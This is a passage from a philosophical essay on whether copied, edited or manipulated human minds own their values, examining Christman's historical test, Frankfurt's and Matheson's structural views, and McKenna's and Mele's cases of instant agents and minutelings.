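The opposite mistake would be to tell her only that a laboratory made her last Tuesday and made her a pacifist. She might well feel that the value was imposed on her. However, the laboratory could give her the same account of her love of medicine, her respect for evidence and her dislike of being lied to. In Christman's test, a person reflects on one trait at a time and relies on her other traits to judge it, but this short history applies equally to the traits she would use to object. The history also leaves out why the recording contained pacifism and not something else. Even if she were appalled at having been manufactured, she could condemn the laboratory and keep her pacifism, as Christman imagines keeping the character that a restrictive upbringing gave him.

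The only description that fits the evidence is that Ines reached this conviction over twenty years, for these reasons, that a laboratory then recorded her, and that the copy began from the recording. How the copy reacts to that history depends on what Ines was like. If Ines cared mainly about whether pacifism was right, and would have thought no less of it had she picked it up from a book in an afternoon, her copy can go through the reasons, find them as good as ever, and carry on. But if Ines was proud of having earned her view among the wounded, and had little patience with people who held strong opinions about war at second hand, her copy has inherited that impatience and is, by the same standard, one of those people. She may come to feel like a fraud whenever she speaks against war, and in time want to be rid of the conviction.

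If so, two copies made in the same way, whose pacifism is supported by the same arguments, get opposite verdicts. I doubt that Christman would mind. He wants a theory that people with very different outlooks can satisfy, and these copies differ over something that matters to both of them. But this means we cannot use his test to decide whether copied values in general belong to the copy.

Even a full and accurate account of how the copy's values arose can be slanted. It could open with "We manufactured your conviction" or with "you are carrying on what Ines began", and a newly woven mind may be easily swayed by the difference. Christman's requirement that reflection be sustained over a variety of conditions helps here. If the copy feels alienated on hearing the harsher version but recovers within days, its alienation was not the settled reaction that the test requires.

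### The edited copy and Omar

The edited copy's history leaves less room for competing descriptions, because Ines's twenty years do not explain the copy's militarism. Any adequate description has to include the moment when the laboratory replaced one value with another. The copy then considers her militarism with a mind that is otherwise Ines's. She remembers the wounded, still loves medicine, and probably disapproves of tampering with people's minds as much as Ines did. Like the kidnapped revolutionary, she has learned that a commitment has a source she would never have accepted, and she would probably want to be rid of it.

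Christman's test can count against the edited copy's militarism without supposing that she lost anything. This is an advantage over Mele's later condition, which does not cover her case. But her militarism would pass Christman's test if she decided that the laboratory had cured her of squeamishness, however rudely, and that reaction lasted.

Omar's pacifism failed the 1991 test because the officer he used to be would have resisted the change. The later test depends on how he would react now, and he would react with Ines's values, which the laboratory gave him. He may be disgusted to learn that strangers replaced his whole outlook while he slept, if his new outlook includes a horror of such things, but he would also judge that going back to soldiering would be worse. He could resent the overwriting for the rest of his life and never feel that pacifism was foreign to him. Tying the test to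 the person's present attitude lets Christman reach a sensible verdict on the believer with a strict upbringing, but it leaves him without a firm one on Omar.

### Weimer's objection from psychological twins

Weimer generalises the difficulty. He does not consider Christman's later theory properly historical, and calls it "counterfactually externalist," because it depends on how the person would respond to her history and not on the history itself. He argues that her present psychology determines that response. The theory will therefore have trouble telling psychological twins apart, which historical theories were supposed to do.

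Christman can reply that the twins share a psychology but not a past, and that each must reflect on an adequate description of her own past. Ann, the colleague on whom the brainwashers modelled Beth, would learn about her years of hard work, while Beth would learn about a dean and the psychologists he hired. Two people with identical dispositions can react differently to different news. Ines and her copy are also psychological twins when the copy wakes. If Ines prizes convictions she has earned, she will pass Christman's test, but the copy may not.

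The reply shows that the theory can sometimes separate twins, but only when their shared psychology would lead them to object to the implanting. Suppose Ann loves philosophy so much that if she learned that somebody had brainwashed her into it, she would call it the best thing that ever happened to her. Beth has all of Ann's attitudes, including this one, so she is delighted to learn the truth about the dean. Both women now pass the test, and whether Beth's devotion is her own depends on how Ann would feel about something that never happened to Ann. That can't be right, at least for anyone who shares the historical theorist's reaction to Beth. A manipulator could also exploit the test by choosing someone to copy who would not mind being brainwashed.

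The laboratory could also add the approval itself. Suppose it replaced the edited copy's pacifism with militarism and also made her warmly approve of having been edited. She learns everything that was done to her, reflects on it in several moods over several months, and is grateful every time. Sustained reflection would expose careless editing that left her gratitude in conflict with her other attitudes, but it would not expose thorough editing, however often she repeated it.

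Christman's defence is his condition about distortion, which excludes reflection that results from factors guaranteeing a particular outcome. His examples include intimidation, drugs that prevent settled concentration, and an education so narrow that a person can hardly raise questions. Whether the condition excludes the copy's reflection depends on how the laboratory edited her. If her attention shifts whenever she starts to doubt the editing, she cannot consider alternatives, and an examiner could in principle discover that. But the laboratory may have made her approval of the editing an ordinary value, which she can state, defend and compare with others. Then nothing in her present mind distinguishes her from a woman who came to admire both war and the redesigning of minds through years of reading, and whose approval is just as predictable.

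Christman can fail the one and pass the other only by counting the approval as a distortion because of where it came from. That would meet Weimer's objection, but the historical judgement would then decide the case, and the person's reaction would be largely irrelevant. Quante makes a similar complaint about cases in which a person feels no alienation although alienation would be fitting. If we blame disturbing factors, he argues, the condition of non-alienation does not decide the case. If we judge the imagined reflection by some general standard of what people should find alienating, we lose touch with the individual whose autonomy is at issue. Schnieder finds that *The Politics of Persons* does not provide the criterion needed to tell distorting influences from harmless ones.

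Christman might prefer to accept the grateful copy. In a note to the 1991 paper, he argues that for any process supposed to destroy autonomy, we can imagine someone who would want her choices formed that way, and who should therefore count as governing herself. But he adds that this desire must itself be autonomous. The laboratory gave the grateful copy her desire, and if we test it by asking whether she would accept it on learning its origin, she will be grateful for that too. In another note, he raises this problem against the philosopher Robert Young, arguing that conditioning can be so strong that a person goes on identifying with a desire after she learns its source.

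Quante proposes that we presume people are autonomous unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, instead of requiring each value to pass a test. Editing a copy would surely be such a reason, however it felt about the editing. But the presumption rests on what human beings are normally like, and it isn't obvious what is normal for a newly made copy.

### Whose life story?

The later test also includes an element that might help, the "diachronic practical identity" that organises a person's life story. A practical identity is, roughly, the set of commitments through which someone understands who she is and what she has reason to do. It is diachronic because it extends through time. According to Schnieder, Christman holds that reflection draws on a person's autobiographical narrative and also continually constructs it. Christman does not think of this identity as a true self waiting to be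 discovered.

Omar has Ines's values but his own memories, so he is not her psychological twin. This would rescue the verdict on him if his life as a soldier organised his story, because sudden pacifism fits that life poorly. However, Christman also says that people actively reconstruct the past when they remember it, interpreting earlier events through their present understanding of themselves. Omar now looks back through Ines's values. He will remember his campaigns with shame, and may dwell on some early doubt that meant little to him at the time. In the story he constructs, his soldiering needs explaining. Christman could insist that the officer's old understanding of his life should constrain how Omar tells it, but none of the five conditions requires this.

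The fresh copy has the opposite problem, since her memories and values fit together perfectly but come from someone else's life. Westlund (2009), in *Narrative Identity and Moral Identity*, summarises an essay by Christman on people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. Christman argues that without autobiographical memory a person cannot feel earlier plans and commitments to be her own in the way autonomous decision requires. If that feeling is what matters, the copy has it in full, because she remembers the arguments from the inside and the resolve formed at the end of them feels like hers.

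A feeling of ownership can be mistaken, though, and the narrative is supposed to be minimally adequate to the facts. If the copy is a new person, she would be wrong to tell Ines's life as her own. A story that began on the morning she woke would be true but almost empty, so no value could clash with it or find a place in it. A more promising story begins with Ines: "I started from another woman's convictions, and I remember how she reached them." To tell it, the copy must go through her memories and learn to treat them as records of what Ines did, while still relying on what they taught her. That would be strange work, but the result could meet Christman's standard, since he requires only that a life be comprehensible over time.

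It is less certain that others would understand it. In *The Politics of Persons* the standards of coherence come from the person herself, but "socially operative meanings" mediate them, and Schnieder argues that this commits Christman to making autonomy depend partly on what other people can recognise as a coherent life. People have established ways of understanding a convert or someone who has lost her memory, but not a woman who remembers another woman's career, especially while that other woman is still working at the hospital. In a society used to copies, "I started from Ines" might be as ordinary as saying where one grew up. Among people who took her for an impostor, the same copy might be unable to sustain the story, and on Christman's test her pacifism might then stop being hers, even though her reasons and history had not changed.

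## The view that the origin of values does not matter

A structural theorist thinks that whether the copy's pacifism is hers depends on its place in her mind now, not on the laboratory or Ines's twenty years. He would find it absurd that the pacifism could stop being hers because her neighbours could not make sense of her life story.

### Frankfurt on making a desire one's own

Harry Frankfurt, the best-known defender of this view, started in 1971 from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or be rid of, a first-order desire. If someone wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire but no second-order volition if he wants to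 feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want it to move him to take the drug.

Frankfurt compares two addicts, neither of whom can stop taking a drug. The unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him, so when it does, he can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, even though he could not stop, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. Such a person "cannot claim that his will was forced upon him."

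A second-order volition is only another desire, however, and Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt's article raise two questions about it. They are why we should stop at the second level, and whether it matters how the two levels came to agree. Frankfurt answers both in later work. On the first, *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (Frankfurt, 2005) describes a wholehearted person as one whose motive doesn't conflict with any of his higher-level desires. He doesn't need an endless series of approvals, only the absence of opposition. Even someone who accepts a trait "in weary resignation" has made it his own, and Frankfurt thinks that we accept most of what goes on in our minds without noticing.

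A desire we do not accept remains foreign to us. Frankfurt imagines feeling a sudden desire to kill a son he loves. The desire is real and occurs in his mind, but it revolts him and he does all he can to keep it from affecting what he does. He compares such desires to twitches of the body. The desire gives him no reason to kill his son, not even a weak one that his love outweighs.

On the second question, Frankfurt thinks it does not matter how a person's levels of desire came to agree. Aristotle held that we are responsible for our characters because we helped to form them. Frankfurt replies that a person becomes responsible for his character by identifying with it, whether or not he produced it. If someone produces a bad habit but later renounces it and struggles against it, he is then responsible for having started it but not for its persistence. The inner harmony that Frankfurt calls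 free will could result from causes indifferent to us, or even from chance.

In a 2002 reply to John Martin Fischer, Frankfurt said that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and that this person would then be responsible for the choices he made because of it. Forces outside our control shape all of us, and Frankfurt saw no reason why it should matter whether those forces include a person with a plan. But he added, in a passage that Mele quotes, that the new desires and attitudes are not really the person's own unless they are fairly well integrated with the rest of his mind.

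### Coherence and the ideal narrator

That qualification matters because someone else can easily produce agreement between a person's levels of desire. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, describes Larry, who goes on stage so that a hypnotist can cure his fear of clowns. The hypnotist, knowing that Larry will visit the bank the next day, implants a desire to rob it, a second-order volition in favour of that desire, and enough responsiveness to reasons to pass the usual tests that consider only an agent's present state. Larry robs the bank and satisfies Frankfurt's 1971 account, yet few people would hold him responsible.

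Matheson agrees with the historical theorists that the desire to rob the bank doesn't belong to Larry, but he denies that we need to know about the hypnotist to see this. On his account, a person owns a mental item if and only if it is part of, or partly grounded by, a coherent set of psychological states, which includes beliefs, memories, cares and plans as well as desires. Coherence doesn't require consistency. Someone who wants to give to charity and also wants not to may be responsible whichever he does, so a theory on which he owned only one of the two desires would be too strict. But coherence requires more than an absence of conflict. A creature whose only desire is to turn on radios has no conflicting desires, but it has nothing for that desire to cohere with.

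Matheson doesn't think anyone can define this kind of coherence in simpler terms, so he offers a way to recognise it. He imagines an ideal narrator who knows everything in a person's mind. If the narrator can tell an intelligible story about why she acted as she did, drawing on her character, memories and plans as well as her immediate motive, her action comes from a coherent psychology. When Matheson gives money to a homeless person with a dog, the narrator can mention his guilt at having walked past others, the change left over from buying food, and the dogs he grew up with. The narrator can say only that Larry wanted to rob the bank and wanted to have that desire. Nothing Larry remembers leads up to the robbery, and he has no plans that follow from it. Matheson contrasts him with Harry, a habitual bank robber whom the hypnotist merely reminds of the attractions of one particular bank.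 The narrator can say much more about Harry, and Matheson holds Harry responsible.

The story draws on a person's memories, which may be false, rather than her actual past. Matheson compares responsible agents to cakes, which normally take mixing and baking but would still be cakes if a god made them in an instant. An agent created in an instant with a full set of apparent memories can therefore own the first thing she does. Matheson presents ownership as one necessary condition of moral responsibility and makes no claim about autonomy. But since authenticity also concerns which attitudes belong to a person, this condition is easier to apply to a copy's values than most claims about blame are.

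### Suzie Instant and Suzie Normal

Matheson explains how an agent without a past could own her values. McKenna argues that it would be arbitrary to deny that such an agent could. He imagines a god who creates a healthy woman of thirty, Suzie Instant, in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens. She believes that her father bought her a pony for her twelfth birthday. She also has values that she cannot shed, and she is proud of the years of effort she thinks she put into them. She has to choose between an action that fits these values and one that violates them. She takes the first, although she is able to take the second.

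The same god visits another world and makes a fertilised egg, which develops in the usual way into Suzie Normal. At thirty she happens to have exactly the psychology that Suzie Instant was created with, faces the same choice and chooses the same way. Compatibilists, who hold that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do, will find it hard to deny that Suzie Normal is responsible. McKenna then brings in Ann and Beth, the philosophers from Mele's story, on the reading in which either could skip a day's work to attend her sister's wedding. His argument runs as follows:

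1. Suzie Normal acts freely and is responsible for what she does.
2. Suzie Instant matches her in every present respect. The only difference is that the causes of one woman's character took thirty years to operate and the causes of the other's took an instant, which seems too arbitrary to matter. So Suzie Instant is responsible too.
3. Suzie Normal's life could, by coincidence, be exactly like Ann's. Ann and both Suzies would then have the same psychology and would all choose to go on working instead of attending the wedding.
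4. After the brainwashing, Beth matches them in every present respect. If Suzie Instant's present psychology is enough to make her responsible, Beth's is enough too.

A historical theorist who is certain that Beth is not responsible can reverse the argument. He can conclude that her present psychology is not enough for responsibility, and therefore that Suzie Instant's is not enough either. McKenna recognizes this and says that the two cases support opposing conclusions.

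The second step is more open to dispute than it looks. Suzie Normal made many choices over her thirty years, and some of them helped form the values she now acts on. A compatibilist believes that those choices were her own even though earlier causes determined them. The two Suzies therefore differ in more than how long the causes of their values took, and treating them differently need not be arbitrary. McKenna himself has since remarked that compatibilists are badly placed to dismiss someone's earlier choices on the ground that they were inevitable. Without the charge of arbitrariness, the argument depends on our reaction to Suzie Instant, who seems to anyone who meets her to be an ordinary adult who knows what she is doing.

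The fourth step assumes that if Suzie Instant is responsible, her present psychology is the whole reason. Mele can say that she is responsible partly because nobody has ever overwritten her values, which is not true of Beth. McKenna doubts that a negative condition of this sort is plausible without a positive one to support it.

### Explaining away the reaction to Beth

Most people who hear Beth's story think she is not responsible for her new devotion to work in the way Ann is. McKenna offers structural theorists four ways to explain this judgment without giving up their theory.

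First, both Ann and Beth are responsible for working through the weekend, but only Ann is also responsible for having become the sort of person who would. So we are right to sense a difference between them, but it isn't in what they did this weekend.

McKenna takes his second suggestion from Arpaly. The dean did Beth a serious wrong by taking away a character she had made for herself, and in one sense this violated her autonomy. We can condemn the dean and ask what Beth is owed while still holding that she now acts freely, so calling her responsible does not require us to overlook the wrong, as we may fear it would.

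He then asks us to imagine dealing with Beth in person. Suppose she insults your child or cunningly cheats you out of money. She understands moral reasons as well as Ann does and could have acted otherwise. McKenna thinks that when we imagine the encounter vividly, it can seem right to treat her as a fully competent adult, even if resenting her may seem misplaced at first.

Finally, someone can deserve blame even when we have good reason not to blame her. Blaming a woman who has just fallen into a coma would be pointless, but that doesn't make her innocent. When the manipulators restore the victim's old character after the crime, as they do with Sally, we recoil from blaming the person who wakes up. McKenna replies that this shows only that blaming her is now pointless. Craig Agule, whose work Cyr discusses in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, adds that blame and sympathy may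 both be fitting yet conflict, which would explain our discomfort without lessening her responsibility.

The last two suggestions work better for bad behaviour than for good. Omar's resignation harms nobody, and many people would admire it in someone else. If we hesitate to give him credit, sympathy can't explain this, since it gives us no reason to withhold praise. A structural theorist could say that we hold back out of tact, because congratulating Omar on his principles would sound like congratulating the laboratory. That might explain why we say nothing to him, but not why we privately doubt that he deserves credit.

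McKenna wants to show that the structural view survives Mele's cases, but he doesn't consider his suggestions decisive and describes himself as undecided. He speculates that we may have more than one concept of responsibility. Suzie Instant's case brings out a concept that concerns what a person is like and what she does, and Beth's brings out one that concerns whether she had a part in becoming that way. He finds the first more elegant but shallower and less worth wanting, and admits that he can't explain why.

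### The three copied minds

The structural view gives its clearest answer in case A. The fresh copy's pacifism is hers from the moment she wakes. She accepts it, nothing in her opposes it, and the ideal narrator can explain her refusal of the arms manufacturer's job by citing the wounded, the arguments and her plans to go on working as a doctor. We need not ask whether Ines's history belongs to the copy, because neither of them needs a history to own the value. If a machine had assembled an identical mind by accident, and Ines had never existed, that mind would own its pacifism too.

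Learning that she is a copy can still make a difference on Frankfurt's view. If it led her to renounce her pacifism and struggle against it, the value would stop being hers. But what matters to Frankfurt is her actual response, and he doesn't require her to know anything about her origins. Christman asks what she would feel after long reflection on an accurate account of them.

In case C, Frankfurt's verdict depends on the edited copy's attitude to her militarism. She may treat it as an intruder, as Frankfurt treats the impulse to kill his son. She may also be torn, since she believes that war can be good and remembers what it did to her patients. If she is at ease with it, Frankfurt counts it as hers. Matheson's account depends less on her attitude, as his discussion of a similar case, Mele's story of Sally, shows. Matheson thinks Sally would be horrified by her new values, not just surprised,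 and would probably suspect that she was mentally ill. Even if she stayed calm, the narrator could not connect her memories of kindness with her plans to kill, so Matheson denies that she owns the killing. By the same reasoning, the edited copy does not own her militarism, because everything she seems to remember would lead her away from it.

The laboratory could fix this with one false memory. Matheson concedes that if the manipulators had also given Sally an apparent religious conversion, like Paul's on the road to Damascus, the narrator could make sense of the change and she would probably own her new values. So if the edited copy seems to remember a town whose people died because nobody would fight for them, her militarism is probably her own too. This is awkward, since the laboratory can then make a foreign value her own by deceiving her further. Matheson could answer that it doesn't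 matter whether the memory is false, because the copy now has the mind of a convert and we don't usually deny that converts own their convictions.

Omar's case counts against the structural view, though how strongly depends on the version. On Frankfurt's version, Omar owns Ines's pacifism as soon as he wakes and accepts it without reservation. Other structural theorists are equally firm. Cyr quotes Manuel Vargas, who thinks that a woman whom manipulators made evil for a single day is responsible for what she does on that day.

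Matheson seems to avoid this result, because Omar keeps his memories of soldiering and they do not explain why he is now a pacifist. But people readily find explanations for their changes, as Beth did when she decided that her old life had gone stale. Omar might decide, within hours of waking, that his campaigns have finally turned him against war. Matheson's narrative explanations include what a person believes about how he came to be as he is, so this mistaken guess could make the pacifism Omar's own, even though it was foreign to him when he woke.

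If the laboratory replaced Omar's memories as well, the pacifism would fit perfectly, but Matheson would deny that the man who wakes is Omar. On a psychological theory of personal identity, he is literally a different person. Even on a theory that makes him the same human being, Matheson holds that he is different in the sense that matters for responsibility. The new man has owned his pacifism for as long as he has existed. This makes case B rather like case A, except that the new copy is in a body that used to be someone else's. It also suggests that the laboratory came closer to killing Omar than to changing his mind.

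Cyr tries to make this view easier to accept. He agrees that a person's present psychology is enough to make him responsible, but thinks history affects how responsible he is. On his account, responsibility increases with control, and a man has less control over his actions if his character is wholly a matter of luck. Omar would then be responsible for resigning, but less so than Ines would be. But the fresh copy had no more say in her character than Omar had in his new one, so her responsibility seems to be reduced in the same way. Cyr's view separates both of them from Ines, but doesn't explain why Omar's case seems worse than the copy's.

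### Whether the wrong done to Omar is the whole trouble

A historical theorist can accept much of what McKenna says about Beth. The laboratory wronged Omar, and our anger at it should not settle whether his pacifism is his own. But the trouble with the value does not depend on anyone having wronged him. If Mele's electromagnetic field had made Omar a pacifist overnight, nobody would have wronged him, and Mele's verdict would be the same.

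Mele also describes a wrong that doesn't remove the victim's responsibility, although he uses the example to make a different point. Phil is a kind man who believes, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. While he sleeps, surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. The surgeons seriously wronged Phil by interfering with his mind without his consent. Yet Mele expects that it would be hard to persuade most readers that Phil isn't responsible for his good deed. The implanted belief did not overturn the values that led Phil to help, whereas Omar's pacifism did overturn Omar's values.

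McKenna's second suggestion therefore explains less than it seems to. A structural theorist could still say that when the field changes Omar, we react to a misfortune rather than a wrong. On this view, we grieve for Omar as we might for someone who had a stroke, because he spent years forming his character and lost it in a night. To answer this, the historical theorist has to show that the loss affects Omar's claim to the new values.

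Frankfurt's own account of caring helps him somewhat. Frankfurt says that to care about something is to want to go on wanting it, and to be ready to refresh the desire if it starts to fade. An officer who cared about soldiering in this way had committed himself to remaining a soldier. He never reconsidered that commitment or let it lapse, so when he resigns the next morning, he goes against it.

Frankfurt could reply that a commitment lasts only as long as the person cares. People lose their faith without choosing to, and we still consider a former believer's doubts his own, even if he once promised to keep believing. But a believer usually loses his faith through things he noticed, felt and thought about. If that is what makes the doubts his own, Frankfurt is wrong about Omar. He could still be right about the fresh copy, who had no earlier commitment for anyone to break.

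## Agents with no past and whether autonomy needs a history

Omar had commitments for the laboratory to break, and the fresh copy had none. Having none may count in her favour, but it may also count against her, since she did nothing to earn the values she wakes with. Philosophers have argued about this by imagining agents who begin life as adults, whom David Zimmerman called "instant agents" in a 1999 paper on personal autonomy without a past. McKenna's Suzie Instant is one example. Only a positive historical condition, not a negative one, rules out such agents being responsible for the first thing they do.

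### Athena, who can drop any value

Athena, a hypothetical agent, comes into existence by magic with her beliefs, desires and values already in place. She can shed any of her pro-attitudes, much as we can refrain from acting on a desire we are able to resist. Mele argues that if she can do this instantly, she may possess her values autonomously from the moment she exists. She would then seem capable of being responsible for acting on them straight away.

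Mele claims that if Athena is possible, her case refutes the view that every possible agent needs a past before it can be responsible for anything. He has never claimed that she is possible. The conditional claim is his main reason for stopping at a negative condition like NFMR.

Athena's power to discard her values at will makes them her own, as years of reflection do for other people. A historical theorist thinks that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own partly because she had many chances to give it up. Athena has had no such chances, but she could discard her devotion immediately if she found fault with it. Hardly anyone else could do this, and Mele's devoted father, for example, could not stop caring about his children. Ines spent twenty years arriving at her pacifism. She probably couldn't drop it in an afternoon, and neither could her copy, so Mele's verdict on Athena doesn't extend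 to the copy. It would extend to a copy of someone who could give up pacifism at will, though one may wonder whether that person's pacifism was much of a conviction.

Athena can discard any of her values, but only by judging it against others that she did nothing to acquire. If she gave up her pacifism, it would be because it conflicted with other values that arrived at the same instant. Someone could argue from this that her values are not her own, but the same limit applies to ordinary people. Ines also judged pacifism by values she already had, and if we trace those back far enough, we reach some that she did not choose.

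### Swampman and the minutelings

A being like Athena might not have any values to shed. In a 1987 address, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends and write philosophy articles. Davidson denied that Swampman has any thoughts. In his view, it cannot recognise his friends because it has never met them, and it means nothing by "house" because it never learned the word by dealing with houses.

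On this view, which philosophers call externalism about mental content, what a thought is about depends partly on how the thinker came to have it. A person can accept this view without accepting the historical view of autonomy, and vice versa. But if Davidson is right, Athena has no thoughts when she appears and cannot yet act, so the question of whether she acts autonomously doesn't arise.

Mele designed another kind of being that avoids this problem. Cloned human bodies grow for years without ever becoming conscious. Technicians then make a complete psychological profile of a real person, including apparent memories that match the person's real ones, and merge it with one of the bodies. The result is a conscious being that can live for no more than a minute, which Mele calls a minuteling. He puts the minuteling and the person whose profile it received in exactly similar situations, where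 each must immediately make a decision that matters morally. The minuteling can make the decision before it dies, but it has no time to grow into its values.

Mele holds that even if Davidson is right about Athena, a minuteling can have beliefs, desires and values because of the causal route by which it got its profile. He doesn't spell out why the route matters, but the reason is easy to see. The minuteling resembles its source because the technicians took its profile from someone who learned about houses by living in them, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson by accident.

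Ines learned what war does to people by treating them, and the recording carries the effects of that learning into the fresh copy, so Davidson's argument gives us no reason to deny that the copy thinks about war. If a machine happened to assemble a mind exactly like the copy's in a world where Ines never existed, a structural theorist would say that mind owned its pacifism. But if Davidson is right, it would have no pacifism to own. So even if structural theorists are right about autonomy, the copy may need Ines's history to have that value at all.

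That doesn't make the value the copy's own in the sense that matters for autonomy. Omar's new pacifism also came from Ines, and his pacifist thoughts are also about war. In the edited copy, the laboratory replaced Ines's opposition to war with admiration but left her understanding of war intact, so Davidson's argument doesn't undermine that copy's militarism either.

It is less clear whether minutelings count as instant agents. In *Instant Agents, Minutelings, and Radical Reversals* (2019), Mele classes them as instant agents who live for only a minute. In the 2025 paper, he considers that they may not be, because they do not spring into existence fully formed as Athena does. If Athena is not an agent and minutelings are not instant agents, a historical theorist might think it safe to adopt a positive condition, since no counterexample would be left. Mele doubts that this would teach us much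 about responsibility. We might instead learn what it takes to be an agent at all, and something about personal identity.

### Taking responsibility for one's springs of action

A positive condition can be very easy to meet. Mele constructs one by adding to NFMR the requirement that the agent has acted at least once before. The fresh copy would satisfy it if she deliberately turned her head to look at a clock before she heard the arms manufacturer's offer. Mele thinks we learn very little about responsibility from this addition. Glancing at a clock can't make a conviction one's own, so an interesting positive condition has to specify what the earlier life must contain.

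John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed one in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They hold that a person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism of her own, a mechanism being the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary practical reasoning. (They treat cases like Cyr's drunk driver separately.) She makes a mechanism hers by taking responsibility for it, and for this she must:

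1. see herself as an agent whose choices and actions affect the world;
2. see herself as a fitting target, when she acts from that mechanism, for what philosophers call the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and respect; and
3. base these beliefs, in an appropriate way, on her evidence.

Most people acquire such beliefs while growing up, by noticing what their actions do and how others respond.

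In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) correct a mistake in their book that the philosopher Michael Bratman had pointed out. They had written that taking responsibility is a historical notion, but they meant that moral responsibility is one, because it requires a person to have already gone through a process of taking responsibility. The correction matters for instant agents because a mind could begin with all the right beliefs about itself, but it could not already have gone through that process.

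Fischer and Ravizza defend the view that responsibility depends on history partly with the example of two drunk drivers, only one of whom chose to drink. Bratman objected that the example shows only that history matters when someone is no longer in control of herself. Fischer and Ravizza concede that the example isn't decisive, but they still think it would be odd for history to matter when control is missing and not when it is present. A structural theorist can reply that we need to look at a driver's past only when he now lacks the abilities that would make him responsible.

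The other examples concern manipulation. Mary has always strongly supported abortion rights, but a surgeon gives her the opposite outlook without her knowledge. Her new outlook responds to reasons, because she would support them again if she saw good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza still deny that she is responsible when she first acts on it, because she has not yet taken responsibility for the mechanism. They think she might do so later, perhaps soon after the operation, and that this might involve finding out about the surgery and accepting the result. Omar's situation is much like Mary's, so on this theory he may be able to make Ines's pacifism his own without spending years on it.

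Mele replies that such examples show at most that a person must not have been manipulated in certain ways, not that she must have a past. A structural theorist can agree with Fischer and Ravizza that responsible agents must see themselves in a certain way, but deny that it matters how they came to do so.

### What Phil's implanted belief shows

Mele uses Phil to challenge the evidence requirement. Once the surgeons have implanted the belief, Phil sees himself as a fitting target for gratitude, as Fischer and Ravizza require. But he did not get this belief from his evidence, because the surgery made no use of his experiences. If the evidence requirement is correct, Phil isn't responsible for helping to build the house the next morning. Mele expects some readers to resist this verdict even though they agree that Phil needed the belief to be responsible.

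An earlier version of Phil appears in the 2000 exchange. He is a hard determinist, so he thinks that earlier causes settle everything we do and that nobody is therefore responsible. He considers responsibility a useful myth and still cares about other people. Fischer and Ravizza deny that this Phil is responsible. They compare him with an addict who takes a drug because he knows that resisting would be futile, and with a sailor who knows that his rudder has broken. Both are passive towards what happens, and Phil resembles them in one way, since he doesn't see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. They call this an incomplete sketch of a response and admit that the underlying intuition is hard to argue for.

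If we apply both replies to the later version of the story, Phil deserved no credit for his charity work before the surgery, because he lacked the belief, and he deserves none the morning after, because surgeons gave it to him. Fischer and Ravizza could argue that the period after the surgery is short. Phil remembers years of neighbours thanking him, and once he thinks about this, which he could do that same morning, his belief may come to rest on good evidence however it began. But then the requirement is so easy to meet that it is hard to see it as the difference between a person who owns her actions and one who doesn't.

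Phil's case is also limited, because he has spent decades as an agent. If we credit him with his good deed, we learn that one of his beliefs didn't have to come from his own experience, but not that someone with no experience at all could deserve credit. Testing that requires instant agents, and Fischer, discussing Mele's book in 2021, was willing to grant for the sake of argument that they are possible. Mele thinks anyone who grants this has to explain why an instant agent's view of itself can't help make it responsible unless the agent acquired that view partly by seeing the results of its own past actions.

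Fischer nevertheless favoured a positive condition, arguing by analogy with other phenomena. Some things do need a past of the right kind. A perfect duplicate of a banknote isn't genuine, because no bank issued it. A note that assembled itself by chance wouldn't be genuine either, even though nothing bad had happened to it. Matheson's cakes, by contrast, would still be cakes if a god had made them in an instant. Whether someone wants a positive condition will depend on whether they think a person's values are more like banknotes or cakes. But the banknote analogy has a weakness, because we insist that banknotes come from a bank only since money would be worthless if anyone could make it, and there is no equally clear reason to deny that a new mind owns its first convictions.

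### Ann* and the opportunity to shape one's values

McKenna supports the positive side by asking why anyone would accept a negative condition. Such a condition could require a free agent to have a history that doesn't include acquiring unsheddable values by bypassing, or it could require only that she not have a history that does. Suzie Instant, who has no history, meets only the second version. McKenna thinks nobody would have a motive to adopt that version without already having a reason to care what happens in the histories of people who have them, so he tries to find out what that reason is.

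He does this by telling Ann's life story in two ways. In one, Ann liked parties as a student and sometimes gave in to temptation. She came to see that her other interests stood in the way of philosophy and worked hard to weaken them. In the other, Ann* is raised by two obsessive professors. She follows them through life, accepts their judgements about what is true and good, and never seriously examines any of this. Her devotion to philosophy becomes as hard to shed as Ann's. Nobody has bypassed Ann*'s judgement in giving her these values, so she meets the negative condition just as Ann does.

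Suppose that brainwashers now secretly replace Ann*'s values with very different ones, which she can't shed, and that she acts on them. If this makes her unfree, it can't be because she has lost a character she worked to build, since she did no such work. McKenna's explanation is that the brainwashers took away her opportunity to shape her values with abilities she had. She never used that opportunity, but having it made her accountable for who she had become. If this is why bypassing matters, a free agent must have had that opportunity in the past, so McKenna infers that the negative condition depends on a positive one. Suzie Instant never had the opportunity, so she isn't free either, however ordinary she seems.

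NFMR may not cover Ann*, because it applies only to people who were responsible for their old values. McKenna thinks Ann* was responsible for hers, since she let herself become the person she was. Anyone who disagrees but still thinks the brainwashing makes her unfree needs another explanation of why it does.

The harm to Ann* can be explained without mentioning opportunity. She cared about philosophy, however she came to, and the brainwashers ended that without asking her. She also had a capacity to judge new values, and they bypassed it. A defender of the negative condition can say that this is the whole harm of bypassing, and that it can happen only to somebody who already exists and has such a capacity. On McKenna's explanation, the harm is that Ann* has values she never had a chance to judge. Both explanations fit Ann*, Beth and Omar, but they have different implications for instant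 agents, who have never had a chance to judge their values and have never had their judgement bypassed. Our reaction to Ann* therefore can't show which explanation is right.

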